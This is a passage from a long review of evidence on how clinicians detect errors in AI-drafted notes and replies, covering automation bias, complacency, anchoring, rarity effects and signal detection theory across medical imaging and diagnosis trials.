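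Flagging a text is also easier than finding the error in it. The doctors picked out the wrong sentence in 69% and 68% of the texts with a wrong diagnosis. On the altered hospital notes, one doctor correctly judged whether there was an error in 76% of notes, but correctly located the error, or found that there was none, in only 42%. In about a third of these notes, the doctor correctly flagged an error but chose the wrong sentence. This may result from how the researchers made the errors. When two statements conflict, a reader without the source has to guess which to change, and a wrong guess at sign-off would leave the original error and add another.

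### What proofreading leaves out of sign-off

In some ways these tasks are easier than sign-off. About half of the documents in each test set contained errors, far more than a clinician would expect in a stack of good drafts. The participants were looking for errors and didn't also have to write a reply or decide on treatment. The texts were mostly human writing that researchers had altered, and a planted error may clash with its surroundings more than one a language model makes while writing the whole passage.

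A clinician at sign-off, however, often knows the patient and can open the chart or look at the scan. Shen's readers had no images, and the doctors who read MEDEC's notes had no source record. Researchers who withhold the source have to plant errors that readers can find without it. Proofreading scores therefore apply only to errors that readers can find from the text or their medical knowledge, and for those errors the scores are probably higher than the catch rates in everyday sign-off. They don't measure how often clinicians catch an invented examination or a missing allergy when nothing else in the note reveals it.

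### Whether omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are probably harder to catch than commission errors. A reviewer can check whether each statement in a draft is true, but nothing on the page prompts a check for missing statements. To notice that an allergy is missing, the reviewer has to think of allergies and then look for them, and do the same for every other fact that might matter. Chen and colleagues, in work on AI reviewers cited by Fox and colleagues, similarly argue that a reviewer can question only the possibilities it can name, so certifying that nothing is missing requires a list of what should be there.

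AI judges have this weakness, but the evidence so far doesn't show it in people. The physicians in Biro's study caught both kinds of error at roughly the same rate, and the radiologists in Shen's caught 62% of omissions and 63% of insertions. Neither result is precise. Shen's two percentages come from 240 readings that weren't independent, and even if they had been, the data would be compatible with a gap of about 12 points in either direction.

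The omissions in these tests may also have been unusually easy to notice. Shen and colleagues counted dropped words, such as "fracture" instead of "no fracture", and findings described in the body of the report but missing from its conclusion. In both cases, the reader has something on the page to compare. In Biro's simulation, the patient's message was on the screen beside the draft, and physicians could supply the missing item from their training in which symptoms call for urgent care.

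A clinician signing a visit note who reads that the abdomen was normal may remember not having examined it, but nothing in the note prompts them to recall an allergy that was left out. People generally find recognition easier than recall, and the difference probably matters more as time passes, so I expect omissions to be harder to catch in notes that clinicians sign hours after the visit. None of these studies tests this directly.

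Clinicians miss omissions even when they have the source. In a review study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians with the source document alongside found 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues regard that figure as an optimistic upper bound. They found no published figure for omissions where a fact is missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might leave a wrist finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the assessment. That mention could alert the reader to the omission or make the note seem complete.

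### Which errors remain in the drafts clinicians use

Clinicians choose which drafts of portal replies to use before they edit them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* compares used and unused drafts for 1,570 messages at Stanford Health Care. The researchers counted errors with a language-model system called retrieval-augmented error checking (RAEC). It retrieves up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies, checks the new draft for errors, and assigns each error one or more of 59 codes.

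RAEC found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 they did not use (0.69 per draft). Incomplete answers, data from the wrong patient, wrong names in the greeting and a lack of empathy were less common in the used drafts. Failures to escalate care were relatively more common, by 1.1 percentage points, as were departures from clinical guidelines (0.9) and missing advice on when to seek further help (0.4).

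This fits what the researchers expected, but the evidence on subtle errors is limited. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so each of these increases represents at most one or two cases.

In a sample of 100 messages, RAEC found clinical reasoning errors in 36 drafts, while a physician found them in 54. RAEC flagged twice as many drafts for poor communication as the physician did. Overall, it detected 58% of the specific errors the physician had coded, and only 44% of the codes it assigned were right. If RAEC misses subtle clinical errors more often than wrong names, the used drafts may be worse than the 0.27 figure suggests.

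The lower error rate doesn't prove that clinicians noticed the errors in the drafts they didn't use. Simple messages probably get better drafts, and clinicians may be more willing to use a draft when the message is simple. Some clinicians may never have opened the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, 80% of messages received no reply, so nobody needed those drafts. The Stanford sample avoids that problem by including only messages that a clinician answered.

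Selection can still change the mix of errors considerably. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 200 contain one obvious error and another 100 contain one subtle error. Clinicians reject 90% of the drafts with obvious errors. They also reject half of all the others, because they dislike the tone or prefer to write their own replies.

| | All drafts | Used drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
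| With an obvious error | 200 | 20 |
| With a subtle error | 100 | 50 |
| Without errors | 700 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 |
| Errors per draft | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Share of errors that are subtle | 33% | 71% |

The drafts clinicians use are better overall, but most of their remaining errors are subtle. Subtle errors appear in 12% of the used drafts, slightly more than the 10% of all drafts, because clinicians have discarded many of the obviously bad drafts.

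Suppose the clinicians then correct 80% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones when editing. They would catch 41% of the errors in the drafts they used, compared with 62% if they had edited all 1,000 with the same skill. A study of edited drafts alone would therefore underrate these reviewers, but counting every discarded draft as a catch would overrate them, because half of the subtle errors were in drafts that clinicians had rejected for unrelated reasons.

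## How seeing the machine's answer first changes the reader's judgement

Unlike a physician who answers a patient's message from scratch, one who opens an AI draft reads a possible answer before deciding what is wrong and how urgent it is. This may partly explain why most of the physicians in Biro's simulation missed the ketoacidosis. Researchers usually attribute such misses to automation bias, complacency or anchoring. These call for different remedies, but a missed error looks the same whichever one caused it.

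### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Suppose a draft renews a prescription at 10 mg, the chart says 5 mg, and the clinician signs. If the clinician read the chart and still followed the draft, that is automation bias. If the clinician never opened the chart because the last 50 drafts were right, the problem may be complacency, which means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. Anchoring occurs when a starting value pulls a later estimate towards it. An anchored clinician might think 10 mg looks high and reduce it to 7.5 mg, but would have chosen 5 mg without seeing the draft.

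Automation bias and complacency overlap, because a clinician who doesn't open the chart is also following the draft despite the contrary evidence there. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both to how people divide their attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to whatever a machine is handling, so they miss its failures. Even someone who looks at the contradicting information may take in too little of it to change their decision. On this account, a clinician can miss the wrong dose without being lazy or believing that the draft is always right.

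| Explanation | Behaviour that would show it | Findings that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | The reader would get the case right alone, has contrary evidence available and still gives the machine's wrong answer | The reader gets the same case wrong without the machine, or follows the same advice just as readily when it comes from a person |
| Complacency | After a run of good output, the reader opens the source less often or looks at it more briefly, and misses failures as a result | The reader checks as thoroughly as before and still misses the error, or cuts back only as far as the machine's error rate justifies |
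| Anchoring | Readers who change the machine's answer still end up closer to it than readers who start from nothing | Final answers are the same whatever value the reader saw first |

If drafts almost never contain a serious error, checking every line against the chart may not be worth the time. A clinic that has never audited its drafts doesn't know how many errors they contain, so it can't tell whether a clinician who checks less is complacent.

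### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence for complacency. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions in a PC flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

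After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Some people in the constant group had a consistently poor routine, so justified trust in a reliable machine can't fully explain the result. People may have less reason to look again when a machine's reliability never changes.

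When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This fits the attention account well. It is also a concern for clinics, where a doctor reviewing a draft may have a full inbox and a patient waiting.

However, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite research in which automation bias also appeared in people with only one task, and grew as the machine's output became more complex to verify. Checking a visit note against a long conversation is harder than checking a gauge, so protected review time may help clinicians less than the simulator results suggest.

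### Wrong advice about medical images

Studies of image reading are useful because researchers can choose which cases come with wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

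| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large gaps are between readings made with wrong advice and readings made with right advice. The radiologists didn't rate the same images unaided, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The experiment also can't separate automation bias from anchoring. A reader who distrusts a suggestion but moves only one category away from it, when the correct category is two away, is still counted as wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says the study has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures to practice because the AI system was simulated.

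An older experiment did include an unaided comparison. It used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and long predates today's AI. Twenty readers viewed 60 sets of mammograms with the CAD output, and 19 others viewed the same sets without it. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software had got half of those cancers wrong. The readers with CAD detected fewer cancers on average, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark. Some of the difference may reflect differences between the readers in the two groups.

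A newer study avoids this problem by testing the same readers twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on ten readers who viewed mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Complacency would lower both numbers, but they fell by only about 5%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Either readers paid much less attention to the cancer itself, which the averages don't show, or they looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

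On normal mammograms that the AI had falsely marked, the same readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The tool displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In the published example of a normal mammogram, the scores were 10% and 35%. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would lower their sensitivity and raise the share of normal mammograms they cleared. Because every reader did the unaided round first, something other than the AI could have caused that shift.

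It is also unclear whether advice from a machine influences clinicians more than advice from a person. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had. If that holds generally, part of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary influence of any advice, and clinicians would be about as vulnerable to errors in a junior colleague's draft as to errors in an AI's.

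### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested a system closer to those that write clinical drafts. In this randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

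Three blinded physicians scored the participants' reasoning. Participants given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered performance only in the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the leading diagnosis.

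Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who looked was therefore probably larger than the averages suggest. A clinician at sign-off has less choice, because the draft is already on the screen. As in the mammography experiment, every participant had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done without it.

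In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system, with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

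In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in 17. They had answered before seeing CORA's answer, so it can't have anchored their first judgement. Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's therefore doesn't prevent every harmful change of mind, though it may prevent some.

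The physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. This difference doesn't establish that the citations persuaded them, because they rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally.

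### The PulmoFoundation trial

The best evidence that wrong AI output does little harm comes from pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model that classifies microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the model's predictions and once without, in randomised order and at least four weeks apart. This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses.

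With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight pathologists improved. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the four seniors 4.4. Median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Agreement between the pathologists improved, and their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. In 477 pairs of diagnoses, the pathologist was wrong without AI and right with it. The reverse happened in 32 pairs, and the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of those, or 0.2% of all pairs.

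This is strong evidence that the model helped overall, but much weaker evidence that the pathologists could resist a wrong prediction, because the prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). Even if the pathologists had copied every prediction, the rate of harmful adoption could not have exceeded 2.3%.

When the model's prediction was wrong, the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, which weakens the case for automation bias because the model may not have changed the result. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI but adopted the model's wrong answer. Of the remaining 27 final diagnoses, 26 were correct and one was wrong but didn't match the prediction. If the pathologist had been right without AI in all 27, then 12 of 39 right answers (31%) were replaced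 by the model's wrong one. If the pathologist had been right in fewer of the 27, the share would be higher.

The same calculation is possible for Chanda's physicians, whose results imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| Right answers given up for wrong advice, as a share of | PulmoFoundation | CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI-assisted decisions | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 17 of 736 (2.3%) |
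| Decisions where the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 (10%) | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| Decisions where the AI was wrong and the reader had been right | At least 31% | 17 of 48 (35%) |

The two figures in the first row differ by a factor of about ten, but those in the last row are rough estimates and could be close. The pathologists also made their two diagnoses in separate sessions, and readers sometimes judge the same case differently the second time, so some of the 12 apparent changes of mind may have had nothing to do with the model.

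The overall harm rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the reader would have been right alone in those cases, and how often that reader then adopts the AI's error. If PulmoFoundation had been wrong in 30% of readings, like the suggestions in the mammography experiment, and the pathologists had still adopted 10% of the errors, the harm rate would have been 3% instead of 0.2%, though they would probably have noticed so many errors and trusted the model less. Making wrong outputs rarer, for example by withholding uncertain predictions, should reduce total harm even if readers get no better at catching the rest. Readers may catch a smaller share of them, however, because people tend to miss rare targets more often (the prevalence effect).

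Too little trust also causes errors, and in this trial it caused more of them than too much trust did. The displayed predictions were right 97.7% of the time and the pathologists 91.7%, so the pathologists would have done better by accepting every prediction. More than 300 of their errors with AI came in readings where the model had shown them the right answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion. Chanda's physicians also stayed with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA had the right one. Urging readers to be more sceptical could easily lead to more of these errors.

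### Experience

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a clearer benefit from experience. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked a normal variation as an aneurysm. The inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The moderately experienced went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the study could have missed a modest effect on the most experienced readers.

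However, Roy and colleagues cite an older analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which CAD raised the sensitivity of the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal images by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by 14.5 points.

These findings may be compatible. Skilled readers get more cases right on their own, so they have more correct answers for a machine's mistakes to overturn and fewer errors for it to correct. They could be harder to mislead on a given case and still come out worse overall. Skill at reading images also differs from years in the job. In the pathology trial, where the model was nearly always right, both juniors and seniors gained, but juniors gained more.

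How much experience helps may also depend on the type of AI error. The aneurysm study tested false alarms, and the least experienced mammography readers differed most from the others when the AI suggested too high a category. An experienced reader can look at a marked spot and recognise it as harmless. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has no particular spot to examine, so experience may help less. If the same is true of text, experienced clinicians would be better at catching an invented finding in a note than a missing one, but none of these studies tested notes.

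### Training and warnings

Training doesn't remove the problem. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Flawed recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier research that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency.

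Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors.

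A more specific warning did better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without warnings about the AI's advice. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The warned group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

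The warned physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This useful gain is about half the size of the loss from flawed advice in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models and are not directly comparable. Because the warned physicians got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't separate their effects. I suspect the traffic light produced most of the gain, since it showed physicians which cases to look at again. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify those cases, and this trial is not evidence that such a notice works.

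### From advice about an image to a finished text

Most of these experiments asked readers to give one answer per case, such as a BI-RADS category or a diagnosis. A visit note may contain dozens of statements, which the clinician approves all at once, and the clinician may never form their own opinion about many of them. In those cases, complacency is a more natural explanation for a missed error than automation bias, because the clinician has not compared the draft with anything.

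A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion has the image on the screen, but a clinician who signs a visit note hours later may have no recording and only a vague memory of what the patient said. If nothing available contradicts the draft, accepting its error isn't automation bias, and warning the clinician about bias won't help. The clinician needs a source to check the draft against, or has to review the note sooner.

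The types of machine error probably also differ. PulmoFoundation tended to be wrong on slides that pathologists also got wrong, so following it often didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Many errors in drafts have little to do with how difficult the case is. For example, a doctor who had heard the patient's answer in the chest-pain consultation would have been very unlikely to record an aspirin allergy unaided. Errors in drafts may therefore be closer to the planted errors in the mammography experiment, where readers would more often have been right on their own.

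Anchoring probably carries over to text more directly. It could explain why the Seoul physicians' edited notes stayed so close to the AI drafts. The Indian eye surgeon noticed that the draft's hair-washing advice differed from his own but left it unchanged, so inattention wasn't the cause. A possible remedy is to show the machine's answer later. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the CAD marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. This is harder to do with a draft, because a clinician who first writes a full note loses most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

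*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested finished text by giving readers simulated AI drafts of radiology reports, some with deliberate errors. Diagnostic accuracy remained stable, but the pilot compared only 30 readings that started from a draft with 29 that started from an ordinary template, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The readers also had the images and were still making the diagnosis themselves, unlike a clinician who approves a summary of a past visit.

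A larger experiment could give clinicians the same patient messages with no draft, a correct draft or a wrong one, and record which parts of the chart they open. If clinicians without a draft recognised a condition such as ketoacidosis far more often than those given a wrong one, the wrong draft would be the likely cause of the misses. The chart records would also distinguish automation bias, in which clinicians read the relevant information and still approve the wrong draft, from complacency, in which they stop opening the chart after a run of good drafts.

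## Why rare errors are missed more often

People miss rare things even when no machine is advising them, so complacency towards a reliable machine can't explain every missed error. Two other causes are often treated as one: the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they monitor, and the prevalence effect, in which they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Anyone who spends a long time looking for something rare is exposed to both, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Shorter sessions, for example, could help a reviewer whose attention fades, but they don't make errors more common, so they may not reduce the prevalence effect.

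### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, people watched a hand move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps instead of one. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar drop, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

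Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

These results suggest that a clinician would catch fewer errors in the fortieth draft of a session than in the first. Nobody seems to have tested this with drafts, but *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested the equivalent in breast cancer screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median size of 35. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they are least attentive to the same women's mammograms. The researchers therefore had software randomly assign each batch to be read by the second reader in either the same order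 as the first or the opposite order. With opposite orders, one reader would often see early the cases that the other saw late. The two should then disagree more often, and the arbitrators who settle disagreements should find more cancers.

The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Pairs of readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they viewed the cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they viewed them in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). They didn't disagree more often with opposite orders either. At 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the software concealed that decision.

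This null result could mean that reversing the order is a poor remedy for a real decline, so the researchers also followed individual readers through their batches. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost identical for the first case and the fortieth (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). The share of women a reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers raised fewer false alarms while finding about as many cancers.

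Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the batches may have been too short for a decline to appear. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024) reanalysed the same data, joining batches into one session when the reader had not taken a break of 20 minutes or more between them. Some sessions ran to 200 women, which takes most readers over two hours. By then they also knew which women had developed symptoms of cancer within three years, so they could count missed cancers as well as detected ones. Sensitivity did not measurably change over the session. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

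The same paper describes one study with contrary evidence. Among 610,104 women screened in Norway, readers detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than at the start of a session, while false alarms fell by 19%. The Norwegian researchers couldn't rule out that readers had set aside difficult cases for later, and the decline in detection is small even if it is real.

The double jump in Mackworth's clock test is over in a moment, and anyone whose mind has wandered misses it for good. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and that difference probably matters a great deal. The reader also decides when to take a break. A draft is like a mammogram in both ways, so there is little reason to think that clinicians miss errors mainly because they have been reading for an hour, and limits on session length would be a weak safeguard.

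The English trial can't resolve the question for clinicians, though. Its readers each examined at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, whereas a doctor may review drafts between patients or at the end of a shift. The researchers also did not measure general tiredness. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled their own pace. The screeners' detection held up fairly well over time under light and moderate loads but declined under a heavy one. Clinicians rushing through a full inbox might likewise miss more errors as they go on.

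### Rarity

The evidence that rarity causes misses is stronger. In their 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures of objects for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each picture stayed up until the volunteer responded, so the misses were not due to a time limit.

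Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts in their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They added them slowly so that the share of cancers in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing anything unusual about the added cases. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, where the share of cancers was 50%.

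| | Routine work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory session, 50% with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in routine work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so all 15 were visible. The difference in false alarms is small and could be due to chance.

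The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no real patients to think about. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, which would have narrowed the gap. But people who know that researchers are scoring them may try harder, as Gertz and colleagues suspected of the radiologists who proofread reports in Cologne. A cleaner comparison may be impossible, because radiologists would soon notice if half of their screening patients had cancer. The 18-point gap is best read as the combined effect of rarity and of the radiologists knowing they were being tested.

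In some tasks, rare targets are not missed more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that rare lesions were no more likely to be missed than common ones, even by novices. It suggests that the search may have been too easy, since there were few errors overall.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing an error. A reviewer may be poor at telling wrong statements from right ones, or may tell them apart fairly well but demand a lot of evidence before acting.

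Suppose a reviewer gives each statement in a draft a score for how suspicious it seems. Correct statements average 0 and wrong ones average higher, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The reviewer questions every statement that scores above a cut-off called the criterion. Raising the criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses, but doesn't change d′.

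The best place for the criterion depends on how common errors are. Let p be the share of statements that are wrong. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given degree of suspicion arises from a wrong statement than from a right one. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer does best to question a statement only when

likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is the odds that a statement is correct before anyone reads it. If half of the statements are wrong, it is 1, and the reviewer should question anything that looks more like an error than not. If 2% are wrong, it is 49, so the evidence has to be 49 times more typical of an error before questioning the statement pays off. With the two bell curves above, this puts the criterion at

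d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the results are as follows:

| Share of statements that are wrong | Criterion | Errors caught (hit rate) | Correct statements questioned | Errors missed per 1,000 statements | False alarms per 1,000 statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 79 | 79 |
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 76 | 36 |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 17 | 2 |

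The reviewer's knowledge and attention are the same in all three rows. When 2% of statements are wrong, a reviewer who aims to make the fewest mistakes catches only 17% of errors and makes about 18 mistakes per 1,000 statements. A reviewer who questioned nothing would make 20, so the review is hardly worth doing if missed errors and false alarms count equally.

In medicine, misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. Overlooking a tenfold overdose is far worse than opening the chart to confirm a dose that was right. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should divide the threshold by k. At 2% prevalence, a k of 10 lowers the threshold from 49 to 4.9, and the reviewer catches 58% of the errors instead of 17%. With a k of 49, the threshold returns to its value at 50% prevalence, and the reviewer again catches 84%.

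A reviewer with a higher k checks more statements. In a note of 30 statements, the reviewer with a k of 10 would stop to check one or two, and the reviewer with a k of 49 would check about five, nearly all of them correct. Someone with a minute for the whole note may not have time for that. Telling clinicians that errors are dangerous therefore won't help much unless they also have time to act on their suspicions or a quick way to look up the source.

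Rarity lowers the hit rate most when errors are hard to recognise. If a reviewer treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 2% lowers the hit rate from 93% to 58% at a d′ of 3, and from 69% to less than 0.1% at a d′ of 1. A plausible error looks much like a correct statement, so d′ is low for a reviewer who sees only the draft. Opening the source raises d′, because a wrong dose that looks ordinary in the draft stands out beside the prescription. A high d′ may also explain why the easy lesion search showed no prevalence effect.

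### How well people fit the theory

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) with one in which they appeared about half the time. Rarity shifted the criterion (how much evidence searchers needed before reporting a target) by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. It had no reliable effect on d′ (how well searchers could tell targets from non-targets). Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

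*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people reported a smaller share of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms. Both rates also tended to fall as the session went on, with no change in d′, the measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. So at least in this task, part of what looks like fading attention is growing reluctance to say "yes". The English mammography readers may also have become stricter when they recalled fewer women late in a session. They had apparently been recalling women on such slight signs of cancer that being a little stricter lost almost no detections.

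The radiologists in the Boston study clearly did not treat a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad. If they had, they would have missed at least 95% of the cancers at 1% prevalence, given how well they could tell cancers from healthy breasts. They missed 30%, presumably because they regard a missed cancer as much worse.

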